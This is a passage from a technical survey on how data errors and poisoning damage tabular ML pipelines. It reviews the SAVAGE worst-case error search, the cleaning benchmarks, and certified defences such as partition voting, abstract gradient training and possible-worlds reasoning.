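Like a gradient attack, a black-box search gives only a lower bound on the worst possible damage. If a search tries 4,700 errors and finds no drop in AUC above 0.02, one of the enormous number of untried errors could still cause a larger drop.

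Even the lower bound needs some care, because a search over noisy scores tends to pick draws that scored low by chance. Suppose an error gives an AUC of 0.70 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between random draws. The lowest score in 100 trials of that error would typically be about 0.65. Zhu and colleagues score a single draw for each setting instead of the expected score, so a tester should rerun the winning error with fresh noise and report the average. It is also sensible to confirm the damage on test rows that the search didn't use, since the error may be unusually harmful for one particular test set.

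If 4,700 independent random errors all do little damage, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,600 errors from the same source would do more damage. Harmful errors could still exist, and an attacker needs only one. If one error in 10,000 were disastrous, 4,700 random trials would have a 63% chance of finding none. A guided search may be much better at finding such errors, but its trials are not independent, so the 95% figure no longer applies.

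Testing more densely doesn't solve the problem, because a pipeline with jumps can behave quite differently between two tested points. But in the cutoff example, someone who knows the filter's rule can calculate the highest possible mean, 2.83, without running the pipeline.

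## What whole-pipeline tests have found

Few real pipelines are simple enough for such a calculation, so researchers mostly study robustness through experiments. Some experiments use errors already in the data, while others inject errors at random or by hand-written rules. Zhu and colleagues' SAVAGE instead searches for errors that do a lot of damage.

### Benchmarks without a search

CleanML is the benchmark closest to everyday practice. According to Chu Data Lab's *Data Cleaning for ML*, it covers 13 real datasets with five types of error, seven learning algorithms and dozens of cleaning methods. It uses tens of thousands of trained models to separate the effect of cleaning from chance. The errors are realistic, but each dataset contains only the errors that happened to occur in it. *REIN* (Abdelaal, Hammacher and Schoening, 2023) compares 38 methods of detecting and repairing errors on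 14 datasets, using both realistic and synthetic errors.

In *JENGA*, Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann (2021) corrupt the data given to a trained model but leave its training data clean. One motivating case is a programmer who replaced missing ages with zero, so the model treated those people as toddlers. Their library can delete, swap, rescale or blur values, and it can select them at random, or based on other columns or the values themselves. In a test on income data, missing values for marital status did the most harm, and missing values for type of employer did almost none. No method of filling in missing values was best in every case.

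Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2024), in *Still More Shades of Null*, ran 29,736 pipelines with 15 imputation methods, seven datasets and six types of model. They chose columns that were related to the label and could plausibly have gaps, such as family history in medical data, then wrote rules for which rows lose values. In six of their ten scenarios, the missingness mechanism differs between training and test data. They found no imputer that was best for every type of missingness.

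None of the four benchmarks searches systematically for the worst case. Zhu and colleagues say such benchmarks typically inject simplistic errors, but that is too harsh on CleanML, whose errors are real, and on Khan and colleagues, who designed their rules carefully.

### How Zhu and colleagues set up their experiments

Zhu and colleagues used seven datasets:

| Dataset | Rows | Columns | What the model predicts |
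|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,000 | 3 | Income above $50,000 |
| Employee | 4,700 | 9 | Resignation |
| Credit Card | 30,000 | 8 | Default |
| SQF (police stops) | 48,000 | 14 | Whether an officer frisks the person |
| India Diabetes | 905 | 17 | Type 2 diabetes |
| HMDA (mortgages) | 3.2 million | 8 | Loan approval |
| Diabetes | 442 | 10 | Severity of the disease |

The three columns listed for Adult are probably a misprint. With three features and a label, there would be only 45 ways to choose a column to corrupt and the columns that determine its gaps. A random search over 100 choices would cover most of them, yet on Adult it did far worse than SAVAGE's beam search.

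They tested four automated tools and four kinds of imputation: mean, median, nearest-neighbour (KNN) and iterative, which predicts each incomplete column from the others. Among the tools, BoostClean chooses a combination of error detection and repair methods, H2O and AutoSklearn build whole models automatically, and DiffPrep is the gradient-based pipeline search described earlier. The downstream model was a logistic regression unless stated otherwise.

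The budget is the share of training rows with at least one error. Missing values affect a single column, and the search normally chooses which one. The test data stay clean in most experiments. Each result is an average over five random seeds. For the automated tools, the surrogate was the iterative imputer.

### Missing values in one column

When fewer than 10% of rows had missing values, AUC fell by more than 0.05 for most methods on Adult, Employee, Credit Card and SQF, with the exception of DiffPrep on Credit Card. When 30% of rows had missing values, most losses exceeded 0.15, except for DiffPrep and KNN imputation on Credit Card and all methods on SQF. Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller losses on SQF to the dataset having fewer highly predictive columns for errors to target.

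They compare these scores with the best AUC that any method reached on clean data, so part of a method's apparent loss may be a gap that already existed on clean data.

Imputers that use other columns generally did better than the simple ones. Median imputation did worse than mean imputation in every experiment, because missing values can flip the median of a yes/no column.

The effect of the search is clearest in a test on Adult with a 50% budget. Zhu and colleagues compared the beam search with 100 randomly chosen dependency graphs, and tuned the ranges and rates in the same way for both. The table gives the lowest AUC that each search found:

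| Cleaning method | Random graphs | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Median | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Iterative | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| KNN | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| H2O | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| DiffPrep | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| BoostClean | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| AutoSklearn | 0.75 | 0.40 |

A model with an AUC of 0.39 ranks a random high earner below a random low earner 61% of the time, so it has learned a reversed relationship.

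The beam search benefited from its rules, which make every pattern depend on the label and on the column that loses values. The table doesn't separate the rules' effect from that of the search itself.

Most patterns do much less harm. When Zhu and colleagues checked these rules on Employee with H2O, 87% of the 5,619 possible graphs lowered AUC by less than 0.08. Only 16 lowered it by 0.24 or more, and a random sample of 100 graphs would have about a one in four chance of including at least one of them. A benchmark with five or ten hand-written patterns could easily miss all 16, but an organisation whose errors follow some arbitrary pattern would probably see far less harm than the worst case.

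### Wrong labels and absent rows

Label errors and selection bias did more damage than missing values when they affected the same share of rows. On Employee, either error in 25% of the rows pushed every tool's AUC below 0.45, about as low as missing values in 50% of the rows did. On Adult, either error in 15% of the rows pushed every tool's AUC below 0.6, lower than missing values in 30% of the rows did.

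Zhu and colleagues explain that these errors change the relationship between features and label more directly. In the earlier example of 200 loans, hiding the home-ownership entry of 25 renters who defaulted made ownership look irrelevant. If the attacker instead relabels those 25 loans as repaid, the repayment rate among renters rises to 85%, above the owners' 80%, so renting looks safer than owning.

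DiffPrep had the highest AUC in three of four cases when only 5% of the rows were affected. AutoSklearn performed well with selection bias but poorly with other errors. H2O was never best, but its results were fairly stable, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its simple preprocessing.

These results are less informative about preprocessing than the results for missing values, because an imputer does not correct wrong labels and a model trained without preprocessing would learn from the same labels. The experiments show that the automated tools failed to repair the damage, but not that their preprocessing made it worse.

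### The model after the preprocessing

Zhu and colleagues repeated the missing-value tests on Adult and Employee with other models. On Adult at 30%, the gap between the best and worst cleaning method was 0.3 in AUC for a small neural network, 0.2 for a decision tree and 0.1 for a random forest. The random forest also kept a higher AUC than the other two, particularly on Employee. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to averaging many trees, which reduces overfitting.

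The choice of cleaning method therefore matters less with a random forest, at least on these two datasets. The cleaning methods also ranked similarly with decision trees and random forests. A team that uses a random forest could run its first tests on a single tree, which trains faster, but it should confirm the results on the forest.

### A searched pattern against hand-written ones

To compare SAVAGE with earlier benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues returned to the India Diabetes data that Khan and colleagues had used. The training data had gaps that were missing not at random (MNAR), and the test data had gaps that were missing completely at random (MCAR). The model's F1 score on clean data was 0.95. The table compares the hand-written pattern with the one that SAVAGE found:

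| Budget (share of rows) | Hand-written pattern | SAVAGE |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.87 | 0.36 |

Khan and colleagues had tried five patterns, so Zhu and colleagues also checked each of these. None gave an F1 below 0.86.

SAVAGE's pattern selects people with at most two pregnancies, no family history of diabetes and a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. The last condition uses the label, which the hand-written patterns don't.

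In a made-up example, 100 of 400 patients have diabetes. Fifty of the diabetics and 240 of the other patients have no family history of the disease, so a patient without a family history has a 17% chance of having diabetes (50 of 290). If the family-history entry is missing for 40 of the 50 diabetics with no family history, only 10% of the rows have a gap, but the chance estimated from the recorded entries falls to 4% (10 of 250).

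Imputation can add a second problem. It fills the missing entries with 0.31, the mean of the recorded entries when yes is 1 and no is 0. Only the 40 diabetics have this value, so a decision tree can learn that 0.31 always means diabetes. This rule is perfect on the training data but useless for new patients with complete records, and it gives false alarms for healthy patients whose entry is missing by chance.

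The gap between 0.87 and 0.36 therefore reflects both searching for a pattern and letting that pattern use the label. Zhu and colleagues could have separated these effects by running SAVAGE without access to the label or by adding the label to the hand-written patterns, but they report neither test.

### Comparison with gradient poisoning

Zhu and colleagues also compared SAVAGE with two gradient-based poisoning attacks on Adult, with BoostClean as the cleaning tool. Back-gradient poisoning, from 2017, traces derivatives back through the steps of training. Gradient cancelling, from 2023, starts from a harmful set of model parameters and looks for poison that would make training settle there. Both attacks edit feature values, whereas SAVAGE could only hide them. The random baseline is the worst of 100 random corruptions. The table gives the resulting AUC:

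| Model and budget (share of rows) | Random | Back-gradient | Gradient cancelling | SAVAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 10% | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Logistic regression, 30% | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Logistic regression, 50% | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Neural network, 10% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Neural network, 30% | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Neural network, 50% | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.34 |

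Random errors did no more harm at 50% than at 10%, so a test with only random errors would have made this pipeline look almost immune. SAVAGE's advantage was large at 10% for both models, and at 50% it remained large for the neural network but nearly disappeared for logistic regression.

If an imputer fills gaps with a constant, an attacker who can edit a cell can write that constant into it, which has almost the same effect as hiding the value. The most damaging edits should therefore do at least about as much damage as the most damaging gaps. The gradient attacks did less, which suggests that they stopped far short of the worst case, so their results don't show that hiding values is more dangerous than changing them.

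The gradient attacks were also at a disadvantage because they weren't designed for a pipeline that includes BoostClean, whereas SAVAGE used the whole pipeline's test score after each trial. A fairer comparison would adapt the gradient attacks to the cleaning step, for example with a smooth backward pass, or give a black-box search over edited values the same number of runs as SAVAGE. The results support using SAVAGE to test such pipelines, but they don't show how strong a well-adapted poisoning attack could be.

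The extended version of the paper by Zhu and colleagues also compares attacks on particular groups. The rival method adds mislabelled rows to the targeted group, while SAVAGE introduced the same number of label errors but could place them anywhere. For 20 randomly chosen groups in Adult, SAVAGE always lowered the group's AUC by more, and in over 90% of cases by more than twice as much. The most harmful errors were sometimes in other groups' records, so checking only a small group's data isn't enough to protect it.

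### Fairness corrections and prediction intervals

Some pipelines include a step meant to make a model fairer. Zhu and colleagues tested four such methods on Adult, using errors that SAVAGE had chosen to increase unfairness. The errors affected at most 10% of the rows. Unfairness was measured by the equal-opportunity gap (ideally zero), which is the difference between two groups in the share of truly positive cases that the model recognises.

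| Method | F1, label errors | Gap, label errors | F1, selection bias | Gap, selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Reweighing | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Learning Fair Representations | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fair Sampler | 0.20 | 0.06 | – | – |
| Fair Shift | – | – | 0.35 | 0.13 |

On clean data, plain logistic regression had an F1 of 0.555, and all four methods scored at least 0.471. Under label errors, Reweighing, which gives some rows more weight in training, more than doubled the gap between groups. Learning Fair Representations had a near-zero gap, but this result has no value because the model recognised almost no positive cases in either group.

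Fair Sampler, designed for noisy labels, and Fair Shift, designed for changes in the correlation between label and group, did reduce the gap. Fair Shift lost little accuracy compared with no correction, but Fair Sampler's F1 fell from 0.32 to 0.20. Zhu and colleagues don't report the gaps on clean data, so readers can't tell from the table how much unfairness the errors added.

They also tested conformal prediction, which gives a range instead of a single number. The standard "split" version sets some rows aside for calibration. For 95% coverage, it turns each prediction ŷ into the range ŷ ± q, where q is just large enough to cover about 95% of the errors on the calibration rows. The true value for a new case then falls inside its range at least 95% of the time on average, if the new cases and the calibration rows are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source in no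 particular order.

The tests used the smaller Diabetes dataset and a budget of 30% of the rows:

| Target coverage | Method | Clean data | With missing values | Rows with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Split | 96.2% | 91.7% | 22.7% |
| 95% | CP-MDA-Nested | 95.0% | 89.0% | 19.6% |
| 80% | Split | 80.0% | 70.8% | 23.7% |
| 80% | CP-MDA-Nested | 81.6% | 73.5% | 20.3% |

For the standard method with a 95% target, the share of patients outside their range rose from 3.8% to 8.3%. CP-MDA-Nested, an extension for data with missing values, did no better at that target. Its guarantee assumes that gaps don't depend on the label once the features are taken into account, and SAVAGE's gaps break that assumption. The results don't contradict either method's proof, because the proofs' conditions didn't hold.

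### Runtimes

Zhu and colleagues measured running times on a 16-core machine, with 30,000 mortgage applications and logistic regression. A complete search, including both finding a pattern and tuning it, took just under seven minutes for mean or median imputation, about 11 for the iterative and KNN imputers, 10 for H2O, 13 for BoostClean, 16 for AutoSklearn and 24 for DiffPrep. The paper's text gives an upper limit of 20 minutes, which doesn't match its figures for DiffPrep.

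The DiffPrep search would have taken more than three hours without the faster imputer as a surrogate. Running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of rows, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that searching all 3.2 million applications would take 17.8 hours. The search on a 1% sample took less than 20 minutes and still found errors that lowered AUC on the full table by more than 0.15. An organisation would therefore have time to repeat such a test whenever it changes its pipeline.

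### Scores from the set that guided the search

In their formulation, Zhu and colleagues use the same test set to guide the search and to measure the final result, and they describe no other held-out set. The reported damage may therefore be partly specific to those test rows.

This hardly matters for the large datasets. If the test set held a fifth of Adult's rows, the standard error of an AUC near 0.85 would be about 0.005. Even the largest underestimate in several thousand trials would then be only about 0.02, which can't explain a fall from 0.85 to 0.58.

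Results on the small datasets are less certain. If the India Diabetes test set contained 50 people with diabetes and the model gave no false alarms, an F1 of 0.88 would mean that it recognised 39 of them, and 0.81 would mean 34. That difference of five patients could come partly from choosing the worst pattern for that particular test set. At the 30% budget, the model would recognise 11 patients instead of 38 or 39, a difference too large to be luck. If the conformal tests used a fifth of the 442 rows for testing, or 88 patients, a drop of 4.5 percentage points would be only four people.

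Variation between random seeds also makes the results uncertain. In the beam-search test on Adult, mean imputation had an AUC of 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.14 over five runs, and AutoSklearn had an AUC of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.16. The median imputer's AUC of 0.36 is therefore not clearly worse than the mean imputer's.

### Are the errors realistic?

Zhu and colleagues argue that "adversarial" here doesn't mean rare or extreme. They note that loan data often lack repayment records for the people most likely to default, that annotators' cultural backgrounds affect their labels, and that census tables have predictable gaps. They add that users can exclude any rule that seems absurd.

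Predictable gaps in census tables are a good reason to include label-dependent errors in a test, but they don't show that gaps usually depend on the label as strongly as in the patterns SAVAGE finds. Under the diabetes pattern, only people with diabetes lose values. In a real clinic, a field might be missing for 15% of people with diabetes and 10% of everyone else, which would do far less harm.

A bank normally records an applicant's income before anyone knows whether the loan will be repaid, so repayment can't directly cause a missing income value. The two could still be related if people in financial trouble prefer not to state their income, or if the bank later moves defaulted loans to a system without an income field. A tester who includes a label-dependent error should be able to name such a cause.

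The experiments also do not show how often errors like these occur. An AUC of 0.58 at a 10% budget is close to the worst result the search could find, so a table in which 10% of the rows have gaps would not necessarily produce an AUC that low.

### What the experiments leave out

Zhu and colleagues injected missing values, label errors and selection bias. They say their framework extends to outliers and duplicates, but they didn't test either. Their results therefore don't cover errors like the typing error in the loan table, which the outlier rule caught too late.

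The experiments also compare complete tools without switching individual steps on and off. DiffPrep, for instance, includes methods for handling outliers, but we can't tell from its score whether these reduced the damage, increased it or made no difference. Feature selection never appears as a separate step. Only the comparison of the four imputers comes close to isolating one step, because the rest of the pipeline stays the same.

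Independent confirmation is also lacking. A limited search found no replication or detailed criticism of SAVAGE from 2026. At the end of August 2026, a citation index of database research listed no papers citing Zhu and colleagues, but it had matched only six of the paper's 55 references, so it could easily have missed some citing papers. Related work continues to simulate errors without searching for the worst ones. For example, *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* trains with one missingness mechanism and tests with another, with 10% or 50% of values missing.

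### A sound test protocol

A test that avoids most of these problems could go as follows:

1. Write down which errors are plausible and why, and set the budget in both rows and entries. Limit how strongly gaps may depend on the label.
2. Divide the clean data into a training set, a search set and a report set. The search may use only the first two.
3. In each trial, corrupt the training set, refit every preprocessing step and retrain the model.
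4. Give random errors the same error type, budget and number of runs as the search. The worst of 5,000 trials will usually look worse than the worst of 100, even if the search has no skill.
5. Rerun the worst errors of both kinds with fresh noise and at least 20 random seeds. Report the average and spread on the report set, overall and for each important group.
6. Switch off or replace one preprocessing step at a time, and apply the same errors again. Then repeat the search on each changed pipeline, because its worst error may be a different one.
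7. Record whether the organisation's usual data checks would have caught each error. Schelter and colleagues built a similar check into their library for data that arrive after training.

The number of seeds in step 5 matters when results vary a lot. With a standard deviation of 0.14, the average has a standard error of 0.06 over five runs and 0.03 over 20 runs.

Step 6 needs a replacement for each preprocessing step, because most models can't train on a table with gaps. The tester can delete incomplete rows instead of imputing, keep a fixed set of columns instead of selecting them, and either skip outlier removal or use cutoffs from the clean data. A pipeline with three preprocessing steps needs four searches, which take about 45 minutes in total if each takes as long as the search on the iterative imputer.

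Such a comparison can show how the typing error of 400 led the full pipeline to drop the income column from the loan table. If the bank switches off outlier removal, the correlation between income and repayment is 0.25, still below the 0.40 for years in job, so the bank still drops income. If it restores outlier removal but deletes loan 3 instead of imputing its income, the correlation rises to 0.75 and the bank keeps the column. The outlier rule discards loan 6 both here and in the full pipeline, so the typing error changed the choice of columns through the false income it gave loan 3.

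## Guarantees that cover preprocessing

Tests and searches can show that damage is possible, but ruling it out takes a certificate. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter a given result, such as a bank's decision on one applicant. If 𝒜 is the pipeline and D the training set, the proof must show that the models 𝒜(D) and 𝒜(D̃) make the same decision on that applicant for every altered training set D̃ within the budget.

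𝒜 has to include fitting the preprocessing steps. Suppose the bank had a proof for its classifier alone, which held as long as at most one row differed in the classifier's input table. The typing error changed a single raw cell in the loan table, but it removed loan 6 from the prepared table and replaced income with years in job in the other seven rows. All eight rows differed, so the proof would not have applied.

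A sound method certifies only safe predictions, but it may fail to certify some of them. A missing certificate therefore doesn't mean that an attack exists.

### Splitting the rows and voting

The simplest certificate that can cover a whole pipeline comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. Their method has three steps:

1. Assign each row to one of k parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on that row's own contents.
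2. Run the same deterministic pipeline separately on each part, which gives k models.
3. Pass each new case to all the models and return the answer with the most votes.

For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder as the number of the part.

An inserted or deleted row changes only one part, so only one model can change its vote. Suppose a bank has 51 models, of which 33 vote to approve an applicant and 18 to reject. In the worst case, each poison row turns one approval into a rejection. After seven such rows the vote is 26 to 25 and the applicant still gets the loan. An eighth could reverse the decision. In general, the number of rows that the vote can withstand is

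ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Here ρ is 7 either way.

Altering a row counts as one deletion and one insertion, because the new version may belong in a different part. A budget of seven therefore covers only three altered rows. If the bank assigned rows by a loan number that no attacker could change, each altered row would stay in its part and count once.

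The rule that assigns a row to a part must not depend on the other rows. If the bank sorted the rows and assigned them to parts in turn, one inserted row would move every later row to a different part, and all 51 models could change.

The bank can compute this certificate from the table it has, even if that table is already poisoned. If the table differs from the clean one by at most seven insertions and deletions, the clean table would have produced the same decision. The approximate bound from Steinhardt and colleagues requires the clean data, and robust filtering requires assumptions about how the clean data vary. Levine and Feizi's certificate requires neither. However, it guarantees only that both tables produce the same decision, which may be wrong.

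### Preprocessing inside and outside the parts

The proof treats the pipeline as a black box and requires only that the same set of rows always gives the same model. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting the rows before training and fixing the random seed. The proof needs no gradients, so it still holds when the pipeline contains jumps and yes-or-no decisions. The bank can impute, discard outliers and select columns however it likes, as long as it fits these steps separately on each part.

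It would then have 51 fill-in values, 51 pairs of cutoffs and 51 choices of columns. If an applicant left the income field blank, each model would fill in a different income, and the guarantee would still hold. An attacker might change a median or shift a cutoff so that good rows fall outside it, but each poison row could do this in only one part. The guarantee also covers hidden entries, because hiding any number of entries in a row counts as altering that row.

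Fitting even one preprocessing step to the whole table removes this protection. Suppose the bank selects its columns using all the rows and then splits the table. One altered row may swap a column, as the typing error did, and so change the training data of all 51 models. The vote may still be 33 to 18, but the number of poison rows that the bank can prove harmless falls from seven to zero.

A shared imputer causes the same problem in a milder form. One altered income slightly shifts the overall mean, and so the fill-in value in every part. Most of the models would probably vote as before, but the proof requires that models from untouched parts don't change at all. Levine and Feizi found this kind of error in the baseline code for their own experiments. The code normalised the images with constants computed from the entire training set, even when it trained on a small subset. They call the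 error minor and corrected it by computing the constants separately for each part.

Shared steps are harmless if poison can't affect them. For example, the bank could convert currencies, apply a cutoff set in advance by its policy, or take fill-in values from an older table it trusts. Which steps are safe also depends on what the attacker can change. For attackers who can only flip labels, Levine and Feizi let all the models share image features learned from the whole training set without its labels. By the same reasoning, a bank that distrusts only its repayment column could fit a mean imputer to all the rows. It couldn't share its column selection this way, because that step uses correlations with repayment.

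### The cost of small parts

Each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. The table shows how much this lowered performance on three image collections. Its last column gives the number of inserted or deleted images at which half the test set is still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Images withstood |
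|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more parts raises the largest possible guarantee, since a vote among k models can withstand changes to at most k/2 rows. But each model then trains on less data, so the models are weaker and agree less often. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 lowered both the accuracy and the guarantee. With 1,000 parts, the vote was right on fewer than half the images, so the last column has no entry. Even the best guarantee on MNIST covers changes to only 0.8% of the training set.

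The label-flipping version did far better on CIFAR-10. With 250 parts, it kept 90.3% accuracy and withstood 124 flipped labels. Part of this gain probably comes from a stronger method of learning features, so the comparison doesn't show how much sharing them helps.

Splitting the training data may harm models trained on loan tables in ways that these image tests couldn't reveal. If a bank splits 5,000 loans into 51 parts, each has about 98 rows. A group that makes up 1% of borrowers would be absent from about 37% of the parts, and the models trained on those parts would learn nothing about it. Using 98 rows to select columns also picks up more chance correlations than using all 5,000.

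The budgets are also small compared with ordinary data errors. The SAVAGE experiments often corrupted 10% of the training rows, or 3,000 rows in a table of 30,000. Even if every model voted the same way, withstanding that many corrupted rows would take about 6,000 models trained on five rows each. Partitioning can protect a bank against a few bad records, but it offers little protection against a faulty form that thousands of applicants filled in.

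Later work has refined the voting. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) assigns each row to several models in a fixed pattern to obtain larger guarantees. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) holds, both voting schemes are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each model learns from as few examples as any method could. Making the pipeline work well on small parts of the data may therefore matter more than improving the vote. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger can't fool a model trained on clean data.

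### Random samples and added noise

Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the rows, so the same row can affect several models. If a bank draws 50 rows with replacement from a table of 1,000, any given row appears in 4.9% of the possible samples, so altering it can change the votes of at most 4.9% of all possible models. The bank can train only some of these models and must estimate the vote shares from them, so its certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

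In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) combine this sampling with random noise on the features, the labels and the new case itself. They bound how much an attack can change the probability distribution of the noisy training sets, and certify the prediction if that change is too small to overturn the vote. They set separate limits on the number of altered rows, the size of the changes to features and labels, and the change to the new case. They assume the attacker can't insert or delete rows.

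The learning algorithm is a black box in this proof as well, so a bank could fit its preprocessing steps after the sampling and the noise, and the guarantee would cover them. Missing values need more care, because a little noise could mask a small change to an income but not its removal. The bank would need noise that sometimes blanks entries, or would have to rely on the sampling alone.

### Bounding every training step

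Voting requires many models. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, instead analyse the training of a single model. They start with its initial parameters, which are known exactly. At each training step, they compute a region that contains every set of parameters the model could have reached under any permitted change to the data. Let M be the training procedure, Θ the final region and J the harm the attacker wants to cause. Then

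max over D̃ of J(M(D̃)) ≤ max over θ in Θ of J(θ)

If no parameters in Θ change the decision on an applicant, no permitted attack does either.

The permitted changes can be small edits to a limited number of rows, deletions or arbitrary replacements. Sosnin and colleagues assume that the order of the rows, the initial parameters and training settings such as the learning rate stay the same. Their equations trace the effect of an altered dataset through batches, predictions and gradients to the updated parameters, but they don't include the effect of an altered row on fill-in values or the choice of columns. If a bank applied the method to its prepared table, the guarantee would hold only for limited changes to the prepared rows, but a single typing error in the raw data can alter all of them.

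Some fitted steps would be easy to add. If an attacker can change one of the seven recorded incomes by at most 10, the mean moves by at most 1.43, and the analysis can start from that range of fill-in values. Cutoffs are harder. Take the earlier pipeline that trains on 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and x, discards x if it is above 7 and returns the mean. Suppose x may lie anywhere from 6.5 to 7.5. Without the filter, the mean would lie between 2.75 and 2.92. With it, there are two cases:

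- If x is at most 7, the filter keeps it and the mean lies between 2.75 and 2.83.
- If x is above 7, the filter discards it and the mean is 2.

The analysis can follow each case separately through the rest of the pipeline, or merge them into one range from 2 to 2.83. The merged range is five times as wide as the range without the filter, and includes means such as 2.4 that the pipeline can never produce. A cruder calculation gives x a weight w between 0 and 1 and bounds the numerator and denominator of (10 + wx)/(5 + w) separately. Its range is 1.67 to 3.5, eleven times as wide as the one without the filter. If training follows, a wide range at the start widens every later range.

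Branching keeps the ranges tight, but the number of cases grows quickly, and each case needs its own analysis of training. Ten rows close to a cutoff can be kept or discarded in up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If the last two columns in the model must also be chosen from five with similar scores, there are ten possible selections, and the total rises to as many as 10,240 cases.

The regions that Sosnin and colleagues consider involve a similar choice. Using a separate interval for each parameter takes little computation but gives loose bounds. Polytopes, which are regions with flat sides, can also represent how parameters vary together. Mixed-integer programs, which have both continuous and whole-number variables, give the tightest bounds but can take a very long time to solve. These programs could represent an outlier filter with a 0 or 1 for each row, and a column selector with a 0 or 1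 for each column.

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) show in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* that such problems can be hard even without preprocessing. Their attacker can only flip labels, and the goal is to find the fewest flips that let a linear classifier give a chosen answer for one new case. One 0/1 variable per row records whether its label flips. They prove that deciding whether fewer than k flips are enough is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast on every dataset. To get a lower bound with less computation, they split the table into parts, solve each part exactly and add up the answers. The sum can't exceed the true minimum, because a set of flips that works for the whole table also works within each part.

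This minimum isn't quite a certificate for a real pipeline. The definition requires the classifier to fit every label in the altered table, but a bank's model normally gets some of its training rows wrong. Such a model might make the prediction the attacker wants after fewer flips, or with none.

Another approach models the filter only through its effect on the attacker. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) do this for models that learn from a stream of data while an attacker watches and adapts. They assume that every poison point comes from a fixed set, which can represent normalisation or an attempt to escape outlier detection, and derive bounds for mean estimation and linear classifiers. But if the pipeline refits its filter to the poisoned stream, the set of allowed points changes, as it did for the fitted filter that Steinhardt and colleagues tested.

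### Every possible completion of a table

When a table has missing values, an analyst can get a guarantee by considering every possible way to fill them in, as in the earlier home-ownership example. *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information* (Karlaš, Li and colleagues, 2020) calls each completed table a possible world. A prediction is certain if the models trained on all the possible worlds agree on it.

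Suppose a bank decides on an applicant with an income of 40 by copying the outcome of the past loan with the closest income. It has three past loans:

| Loan | Outcome | Possible incomes |
|---|---|---|
| A | repaid | 38 |
| B | defaulted | 20, 30 or 45 |
| C | repaid | 25 or 40 |

There are six possible worlds. To find out whether the prediction is default in any of them, the bank needs to check only the one most favourable to default. In that world, the defaulted loan has the possible income closest to the applicant's and the repaid loans have the possible incomes furthest from it, so B has 45, C has 25 and A has 38. A is still the closest loan, so the prediction is repayment in all six worlds and is therefore certain. If B's income could be 41 instead of 45, B would be closest in this world and the prediction would no longer be certain, although it would still be repayment in the other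 five.

This shortcut works for any number of neighbours when there are two classes. With 1,000 rows and five possible versions of each, there are about 10⁶⁹⁹ worlds, but the check needs only 5,000 similarity scores. Karlaš and colleagues also give a fast way to count the worlds that produce each prediction, and use the counts to decide which row a person should clean next. Once the predictions for all the validation rows are certain, filling the remaining gaps correctly can't change those predictions.

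If a prediction is certain, it holds for any imputer that picks its values from the lists of candidates, because the table it produces is one of the possible worlds. But the lists must be finite and include the true values, and the labels must be correct. The shortcut also requires choosing each row's version separately. If the pipeline standardises incomes with a fitted mean and standard deviation, one row's value affects the distances of all the others, and the most favourable world is no longer easy to find. A fitted outlier cutoff or column selection has the same effect.

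*Learning from Uncertain Data* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to ridge regression and to values that can lie anywhere in a range. Its tool, ZORRO, computes a region containing every model that could result from any possible version of the data. Both features and labels can be uncertain.

The difficulty already appears with a line through the origin and two data points. The first point has x = 1 and y = 2. The second has y = 4 and a missing x between 1.5 and 2.5. The least-squares slope is

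(2 + 4x) / (1 + x²)

which falls from 2.46 at x = 1.5 to 1.66 at x = 2.5. Interval arithmetic bounds the numerator and the denominator separately, and gives a slope between 1.10 and 3.69. The result is so wide because it combines the numerator for one value of x with the denominator for another.

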